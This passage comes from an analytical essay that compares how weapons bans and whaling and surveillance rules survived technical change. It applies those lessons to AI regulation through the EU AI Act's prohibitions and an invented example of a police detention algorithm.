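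Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon allow a closer comparison, because the same company asked the same customer for two limits. It based the limit on autonomous weapons on Claude's unreliability and the limit on surveillance on an argument from competence. The Pentagon rejected both, but it soon gave OpenAI a firmer limit on surveillance than on autonomous weapons. The firmer limit was therefore in the area where Anthropic had argued from competence, though the Pentagon may simply have conceded what it valued less.

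### A rule can outlive its argument

The mine ban shows why people should keep the argument for a rule separate from the rule's terms. Campaigners persuaded governments by describing what mines could not do, but the ban applies to mines regardless of their capabilities.

The same argument can lead to very different rules. Captain Crozier argued that bombs dropped from balloons could not be aimed well, and won a ban that expired after five years. In 1907 Italy used similar reasoning to propose a ban that would have covered only balloons nobody could steer. If the delegates of 1899 had kept their first version, which was permanent, countries that joined it would have had to withdraw or break the rule to bomb from the air. Because the ban expired instead, France could decline to sign again.

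The moratorium on commercial whaling also outlasted the argument for it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) describes how the International Whaling Commission voted for the moratorium in 1982. Some campaigners argued that whales were intelligent and that hunting them was cruel, but governments justified the moratorium as a temporary measure while scientists were unsure how many whales were left. Scientists later judged that several populations, including some minke whales, were not endangered. The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it required three-quarters of the votes. If all 89 members in 2012 had voted, 23 could have kept it by voting against lifting it.

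Voting rules and expiry dates determine which side has to act. The balloon ban had an expiry date, so its supporters had to win a new agreement to keep it. The whaling moratorium stays in force unless its opponents win a large majority to end it. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended without a vote to repeal it, because the legislature only had to let it expire.

A rule can lose support if it is kept after the argument for it has failed. Those who accepted it only because of uncertainty have reason to feel cheated if it remains once the uncertainty ends. Norway, Iceland and Japan came to see the moratorium on commercial whaling as unfair, and several Caribbean and African states joined them in defending a right to use natural resources sustainably. In 2006 they narrowly passed a declaration against the moratorium at the International Whaling Commission. Norway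 had resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Iceland did so in 2006, both relying on formal objections that they said exempted them. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

The five countries that left the mine treaty made no such complaint, and cited the threat from Russia instead.

### What kind of dispute a better machine starts

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a norm's application, in which people agree that the norm is right but disagree about how it applies, from disputes over its validity, in which they question whether to have it at all. They argue that disputes over application usually strengthen a norm by making it clearer, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it.

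Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of disputes over application is the responsibility to protect, which governments endorsed at the UN in 2005. It holds that each state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other states should step in if it fails badly. In 2008 France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke it when Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments rejected the idea, and it became clearer that natural disasters do not normally count. By contrast, the dispute over whaling widened from exceptions for science and for indigenous hunters to whether commercial whaling should be banned at all. They blame uncompromising campaigns, threats of American sanctions and the lack of a body to settle disputes.

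*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to six cases. The four modern cases were the bans on torture and commercial whaling, the responsibility to protect, and the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court. The two historical cases were privateering (state-licensed attacks on enemy shipping by private vessels) and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed their validity by attacking their core claims. They tended to survive disputes over how to apply them, as long as those disputes did not become permanent. In the modern cases, disputes shifted from application to validity when people thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

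A technical improvement can start a dispute over a rule's application or its validity, depending on how the rule relates to its argument. If a rule bans a weapon outright, a new version first raises the question of whether the ban applies to it. Delegates at Oslo faced that question over self-destructing mines and decided that the ban would cover them. If people still defend the rule mainly by pointing to a fault that the new version fixes, opponents can challenge the rule's validity by saying that the reason for it is gone. The Pentagon argues this way for its self-destructing mines, although the United States never joined the treaty.

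A rule can also make fixing the fault a condition of use, as Virginia does by requiring police facial recognition to be at least 98% accurate. A company whose software meets that standard has no need to challenge the rule.

AI may also make disputes over application harder to settle. The questions raised by dazzling lasers and self-destructing mines stayed much the same for years, but AI developers release new models every few months, and each model could reopen the argument over whether a limit still applies. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right that permanent disputes are dangerous, these repeated arguments could weaken a norm even if nobody attacked it directly.

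### Whether norms die

Panke and Petersohn argued in *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) that a norm starts to erode when states violate it and nobody punishes them. Their cases included the norms against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. In a later study of six cases, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they examined why some challenged norms disappear while others only shrink. Either outcome required challengers who were stronger than the norm's defenders. Which one followed depended on how precise the norm was and how stable the circumstances around it were. States could narrow a vague norm by reinterpreting it, but they abandoned a precise one when circumstances changed because it left no room for reinterpretation.

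The balloon declaration fits this account well. Its ban on dropping projectiles from balloons was too precise for anyone to read as allowing a French airship to bomb an arsenal. Aircraft were also changing quickly, and most of the countries with strong air programmes opposed the declaration. The mine ban is also precise, and security conditions in eastern Europe changed sharply after 2022. But the countries that wanted mines were not strong enough to change the rule for everyone else, so they withdrew from it.

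Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms described as dead usually are not. They re-examined the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They found that these norms had instead become obsolete, changed or been replaced by others. They see a norm as part of a larger set of rules, able to survive even widespread violation.

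On this view, the balloon ban became obsolete, but its purpose survived. The 1907 delegates had already protected undefended towns from air attack, and later law protects civilians from bombing far more fully. A historian who looks only at the declaration will call the ban a failure, but may not after considering how the legal protection of civilians developed.

The choice of measure also matters for rules still in force. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes how scholars look at a norm's legal status, how well states comply with it, or how widely they endorse it, and often reach competing conclusions. The mine treaty is still binding law, and only one member is known to be laying new mines, but support for the treaty in eastern Europe has clearly fallen.

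### Weapons that few officers wanted

The laser ban is the best evidence that principled prohibitions last, but it was also an easy test, because few officers wanted the weapon.

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared restraints in the Second World War on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on using gas. He found that each military organisation's preferred way of fighting explained its behaviour better than how clear, long-standing or widely accepted the rule was. Few officers in the main European armies championed gas, which helps to explain why those armies did not use it in battle while their countries' air forces bombed cities.

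Military preference does not fully explain which prohibitions lasted. Some of President Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons on the Japanese-held island of Iwo Jima, but American forces did not use it. Fear of retaliation, and not only the prohibition, may have contributed to that restraint.

States have enforced the norm against chemical weapons unevenly. Sustainable Security's *Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* calls the attacks in Syria an unparalleled test of the norm, and judges that the international response reaffirmed chemical arms as a special category. International inspectors began work soon after Britain reported the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. They did not investigate alleged chemical attacks by Sudan's government in Darfur in 2016, and their organisation even admitted Sudan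 to its executive council, according to War on the Rocks. Chemical weapons were banned in both places, so the argument against them cannot explain the difference.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, because the United States held back even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. But in a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans were more willing to support a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when it was more likely than a conventional strike to succeed. For many of those respondents, even the best-known weapons taboo seems to have depended partly on how well the alternatives worked, though a president might not decide as they did.

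### Value, threat and powerful supporters

Whether governments accepted a weapons ban matches the weapon's military value more closely than the kind of argument made for the ban. Governments gave up balloons when they were nearly useless, but refused to do so again when airships looked promising. They also gave up blinding lasers, while the United States and Russia have blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons, which both value.

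This explanation is weaker than it looks, because people are tempted to infer a weapon's value from what governments did about it. Campaigners can also change how officials judge that value, so value and moral argument are not fully independent. Opponents of mines published studies finding that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, and governments that had once considered mines indispensable later destroyed millions of them.

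A growing threat explains when governments abandoned or loosened some prohibitions, while technology does not. The five countries left the mine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, and New Orleans loosened its limits on facial recognition after murders rose. But Norway also borders Russia and remains in the treaty, so a threat may give a government a reason to leave without being enough to make it leave.

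The effect of stigma is harder to assess because nobody can observe the withdrawals it may have prevented. After the five countries gave notice of withdrawal, at least 22 other members and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, and at least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). None of the five changed course. But the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty that year (Landmine Monitor, 2025), and stigma may have kept other governments from leaving. People also often take a norm's survival as evidence that breaking it carries a stigma, so using stigma to explain that survival risks circular reasoning.

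Support from great powers clearly helped the laser ban, which passed after the United States changed its position. Such support is not essential, because the mine ban has lasted since 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Nor was it enough for the balloon ban, because Britain and the United States supported renewal but the countries with airships stayed out. A ban's survival seems to depend on whether the states most able to use the weapon accept it.

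### Why clear lines help

Governments may find a ban on a kind of weapon easier to enforce than a limit on how much harm the weapon does. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues explain this in *Why norms are categorical* (2018) with a model of two governments that each decide whether to punish a third. Neither wants to punish alone, and they cannot agree on the facts beforehand.

Suppose the rule is to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians, and each of two observers has only its own rough estimate of the deaths. If one observer's estimate is exactly 1%, there is about a 50% chance that the other's is lower and that the other will do nothing. In one of the model's examples, punishing then has an expected payoff of 2 and holding back a payoff of 3, so the observer holds back. It will also hold back at estimates slightly above 1%. The other observer expects this and raises its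 own cut-off, and each keeps raising its cut-off in response to the other until neither punishes anyone. With different payoffs, both would end up always punishing.

A rule against chemical weapons avoids this problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government used them, and two observers each test for residue with a test that is wrong 5% of the time. An observer that finds residue can be 79% sure that the other found it too. If each observer needs less certainty than that to act, both can follow the rule.

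An argument from incapacity often leads to a threshold, such as allowing a machine once it makes fewer mistakes than people. Governments that estimated the machine's error rate from different battles would be in much the same position as the observers near 1%. A rule that a person must approve each attack looks more like a ban on a kind of weapon, though governments might disagree about what counts as approval. The argument for the mine ban was about incapacity, but the ban has no threshold, which may help explain why it has lasted better than the argument alone would suggest.

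Thresholds can work if everyone relies on the same measurement. Virginia's 98% rule uses a score that a federal laboratory publishes, so nobody has to guess what others have seen. But a clear line is not enough by itself, since the ban on bombing from airships did not last even though anyone could tell whether an airship had dropped a bomb. Panke and Petersohn's findings suggest that precise rules are harder to adapt when circumstances change, so clear wording may make a rule easier to enforce but also make states more likely to abandon it under pressure.

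### What seven cases can prove

Seven hand-picked cases cannot show that any of these explanations is correct. Even if each of the six factors (military value, threat, clear lines, stigma, great-power support and the kind of argument) could only be high or low, they could combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. The laser ban combined a principled argument with low military value and American support, so it cannot show which of these made the ban last.

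The cases also influenced each other. Governments took up lasers and mines at the same review conference, and campaigners against autonomous weapons copied both earlier campaigns. Several cases are unfinished, and the seven include treaties, city laws and a company's contract. All are prominent disputes about changing technology, which leaves out prohibitions that lasted without dispute.

The evidence suggests that the kind of argument matters most before a rule exists. Crozier's argument helped turn a permanent ban into a temporary one, and an argument about errors gave Virginia's lawmakers a condition for allowing facial recognition again. Once states have accepted an unconditional rule, as with mines, the original argument for it seems to matter less than how much they value the weapon and whom they fear. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests heavily on the mine ban.

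Comparing the mine ban with the 2008 cluster munitions treaty could help show whether a technical exception keeps members from leaving or encourages them to stretch the rule. Many of the same organisations campaigned against both weapons by pointing to the danger to civilians, but the cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons that can detect and engage single targets. Lithuania left that treaty in March 2025 despite the exception. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it, so simply comparing the number of departures from each treaty would be misleading.

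Comparing the other Hague declarations of 1899, on expanding bullets and gas shells, would help to separate the effect of principle from that of military value. Neither declaration had an expiry date, yet the ban on gas failed in the First World War. A permanent rule against a cruel weapon can therefore also fail early.

Biological weapons may later provide a better test. Governments agreed to ban them in 1972, when armies doubted that they could control where a disease would spread. The Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme. If biotechnology makes these weapons easier to aim, governments will have to decide whether to uphold the ban even though the weapons have become more useful, a choice they have hardly faced with the laser ban.

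## Writing rules that hold when systems improve

The ban on anti-personnel mines may have lasted partly because its operative rule left out the faults that campaigners had complained about. If critics of an AI system took this as a reason to stop talking about its mistakes, which the next version may not make, they would give up some of their most effective arguments.

### Why critics should still point out mistakes

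Raji and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They thought scholars, journalists and policymakers worried about making systems ethical before asking whether the systems did anything useful. A product's failure is easier to measure than its injustice, and its maker can hardly reply that failure doesn't matter. Critics can also use consumer law to challenge false advertising without waiting for new rules on AI.

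The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. It also relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

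A police chief and a civil liberties lawyer can agree that a tool with so many errors is a bad one, even if they never agree on whether the state should judge offenders by prediction at all. But the ministry's order left the service free to use an improved version, which shows the limit of an argument based on errors.

General-purpose AI is harder to check. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that representative tests are difficult to design and that some faults appear only in real use. The burden of proof therefore matters, because an inconclusive test counts against whichever side bears it.

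### When a stated limit falls

Critics who say that a machine cannot do something lose credibility if it later can. In 2022, Raji and colleagues considered it premature to fear AI that works too well. Their evidence about failed products still stands, but by 2026 AI models could, without human help, take over a hardened test network that nobody was actively defending. Anyone who had used the product failures to dismiss that danger would have had to change their argument.

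A measurement reported with its date is safer than a forecast. The finding that OxRec misjudged a quarter of cases will stay true as algorithms improve, but the claim that no algorithm can predict reoffending may turn out to be false.

Some tasks may be impossible however good the engineering is. Raji and colleagues give the example of identifying criminals from their faces. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, says much the same about reading emotions from outward signs. People can look calm when they are angry, and a better model cannot find information that isn't in the face.

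If that is right, the objection will still hold as systems improve. But it applies only to particular kinds of evidence, and a system that also measured heart rate might do better. A critic who had called the whole task impossible would then seem less credible than one who had said only that current products fail.

### A machine that decides whom to detain

Suppose a police force arrests 10,000 people a year, 500 of whom would commit a violent offence if released. The force can let either its officers or an AI system choose whom to hold. The table gives invented results for the officers and for three versions of the system.

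| Who decides | People detained | Would have committed a violent offence | Would not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| First version | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Later version | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Perfect version | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Compared with the officers, the later version detains 150 fewer people who would have done nothing violent and prevents 150 more violent offences. Even so, six in ten of the people it detains would have done nothing violent. The perfect version makes no mistakes, but it still locks people up for offences they have not committed.

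Lawmakers who saw only the first version could write several kinds of rule, which would treat the later version very differently.

| Rule | First version | Later version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Illegal | Illegal | Gives up the benefits of a better system |
| Performance standard | Illegal | Legal | Someone has to measure the errors |
| Duty of human control | May only advise | May only advise | Officers may approve everything |
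| Two-part rule | Illegal if it relies on profiling alone, otherwise legal with safeguards | The same | Police may design the system to fall just outside the ban |
| Ban with an expiry date | Illegal until the date | Illegal until the date | The date may not match the technology |
| Duties that grow with capability | Legal with basic duties | Legal with stricter duties | Someone has to notice the improvement in time |

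### A flat ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans ten practices. The first eight, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- some kinds of social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
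- reading emotions at work or in schools
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police, with exceptions such as searching for missing people

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

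The ban on crime prediction would cover the detention system if it relied only on characteristics such as a person's address or debts. The reason given in the Act's *Recital 42* is that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". This is an argument from principle, so it applies equally to the first version of the system and to a perfect one.

The European Commission's *Recital 44* justifies the ban on emotion-reading systems by citing their "limited reliability", their intrusiveness, and the power that employers and schools have over people. Lawmakers did not make the ban depend on reliability, so a system that read emotions accurately would also be illegal. They exempted medical and safety uses, which makes more sense if the problem is what an employer might do with the systems than if the problem is that they don't work.

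A flat ban does more harm as the technology improves. If the later version is available to the force, leaving the decision to officers results in 150 more needless detentions and 150 more violent offences than using it would. A supporter of the ban can answer that officers should not lock people up because of predictions either. That position is consistent, but it would require changing much more than the law on AI.

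### Permission for systems that perform well

John Lewis's *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) proposes rules modelled on the 1996 mines protocol, which allows mines that meet technical limits such as a maximum failure rate. Lewis thought the law of war should minimise suffering, and he set aside the objection that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

Under Lewis's proposal, the legality of using a fully autonomous weapon (FAW) would depend mainly on how well it recognises civilians, where it operates, whether the enemy wears uniforms, and how closely a person supervises it. A robotic submarine far from civilians would raise few problems. Using the weapons in densely populated areas might be illegal "until FAW technology develops further". Lewis wanted them to distinguish combatants from civilians as well as a human soldier does.

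Lewis's best argument was that a modest rule powerful states mostly obey might spare more civilians than a strict one they reject. The United States, China and Russia refused to join the mine treaty, but he found that states outside it had generally followed the weaker protocol. He was writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has been a much harder test of restraint.

This kind of rule permits a system once it has improved enough, so it suits people who object only to mistakes. Lewis did not specify how good the weapon's sensors would have to be or who would test them. For the detention system, even a precise standard would be hard to apply, because nobody can see whether a person in custody would have committed an offence if released.

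The force could find out by releasing 100 randomly chosen people whom the later version recommended detaining. About 40 of them would commit a violent offence, and the result would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most police forces would refuse to do that, so they would have to rely on estimates, which the system's supporters and critics would dispute.

### A duty of human control

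In 2020, Rosert and Sauer proposed a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and Sauer argues for it again in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). The duty would apply to every weapon, however accurate it became.

Inspectors can't see from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input, but a court could check a police force by asking for records of who made each decision and why.

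The AI Act already has a duty of this kind for live facial recognition. The police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority says human involvement must contribute meaningfully to a decision and not be merely symbolic.

That becomes harder as the system improves. Suppose an officer reviews the 1,000 people whom the later version wants to detain and releases 100 of them. If the officer's choices are no better than chance, about 40 of those released will commit a violent offence and 60 won't. Officers who see such results will probably start approving every detention. Review helps when the officer knows something the system doesn't, for example that a suspect's violent ex-partner made a false complaint.

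The duty therefore remains even as the person contributes less and less to accuracy. Its supporters then need a reason other than catching errors, such as the view that a person must answer for every detention.

### Banning some uses and regulating the rest

The AI Act bans crime predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A system that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime is instead "high-risk", so it is legal but must meet requirements such as human oversight.

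In a two-part rule, lawmakers can base the ban on a principled argument and the conditions for permitted uses on capability-contingent ones. Under such a rule, officers could not use the detention system to hold people because of their debts, however accurate it was, but they could use it to help assess evidence from the arrest if it worked well enough.

Police have an incentive to move a system from the first group to the second. They could add one fact about the arrest and say that the system no longer relied solely on profiling. The Commission's guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and the guidelines do not define the boundary between national security and policing.

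The ban has applied since February 2025, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the duties for high-risk uses of this kind will apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force that moves its system just outside the ban can avoid those duties as well, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

### Expiry and review dates

A ban on the detention system could expire after five years, as the balloon ban did. If the later version arrived after two years, the police would have to wait another three to use it. If it arrived after eight, the ban could lapse while the system was still worse than the officers.

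A review date avoids the second problem, because the ban continues unless somebody changes it. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Its first report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May. Most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience of the bans. The Commission also analysed reports of AI incidents, but only up to the end of May 2025, almost a year before it published its findings.

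Seven weeks after the report, the European Union adopted the law that added the two bans on sexual material. EDRi, a European digital rights network, agreed that the harms were real but complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the bans through the wrong process when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing the list. The annual review did not prevent lawmakers from acting quickly, but it does not seem to have prompted them to act.

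The European Commission reviews the list of banned practices by asking whether it misses a harmful new practice and whether other laws leave a gap. The maker of an improved system can't use either question to get a ban lifted, and only new legislation can change the list. The list of high-risk uses is easier to shorten because the Commission can remove a use itself if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce protection overall.

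### Duties that grow with capability

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the two newest bans, ties part of them to what a system can do. A company may not sell a system designed to produce the banned material. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if the system's capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". For adult images, a generator too crude to make realistic pictures of a real person would not meet that description, but a better one might.

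The safeguards have to improve too, because they count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies and regulators therefore have to keep up with new ways of both misusing the systems and preventing misuse. The rule for users forbids them to use any AI system for the purpose of making the material, whatever its safeguards.

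For the detention system, lawmakers could require a judge to review every detention within a day once the system outperformed officers. They could also limit how many people the police may assess with it. A system that works well may need tighter rules because officers would probably question it less and the police would be tempted to use it more widely.

The later version detains 600 of the 9,500 arrested people who would have done nothing violent, or about 6.3%. A rule that limited only the error rate would allow the police to assess a million residents with this system, which at the same rate would detain about 63,000 people who would have done nothing violent.

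As with AI developers' own thresholds, somebody has to notice that the system has crossed the threshold, and the company or police force that knows first may prefer not to disclose it. Lawmakers also have practical reasons to avoid triggers. The Commission proposed starting the duties for high-risk systems once technical standards were ready, but the final law uses fixed dates. According to Paul, Weiss, fixed dates give businesses more certainty, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

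### Using several arguments at once

Opponents of emotion recognition often combine arguments. Marda and Jakubowska, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, call it both scientifically dubious and fundamentally inconsistent with human rights. If researchers showed that it worked, the human rights objection would remain. Different arguments also persuade different people. An employer who doesn't care about workers' privacy may still not want to pay for software that misreads them.

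But opponents can choose which argument to answer. Lewis noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons made both legal and ethical objections. He set aside the claim that killing by machine is inherently wrong, replied mainly to the claims about civilians and accountability, and openly explained why. A company selling detention software could simply publish its improved error rate and say that it had listened to its critics.

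Critics can also seem to contradict themselves when they say that a system doesn't work and that it would be dangerous because it works so well. Both can be true of different versions, so it helps to say which version each objection is about. One reason to stop using the first version now is that 800 of the 1,000 people it detains would have done nothing violent. Even the perfect version would imprison people for things they have not done, so there is also a reason not to wait for it.

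Each argument can also support its own rule. The errors could justify suspending all use of the system, including to advise officers, until it passes an independent test. The presumption of innocence could justify permanently banning any version from detaining people because of their characteristics alone. If a more accurate version passed the test, the suspension could end without affecting the ban.
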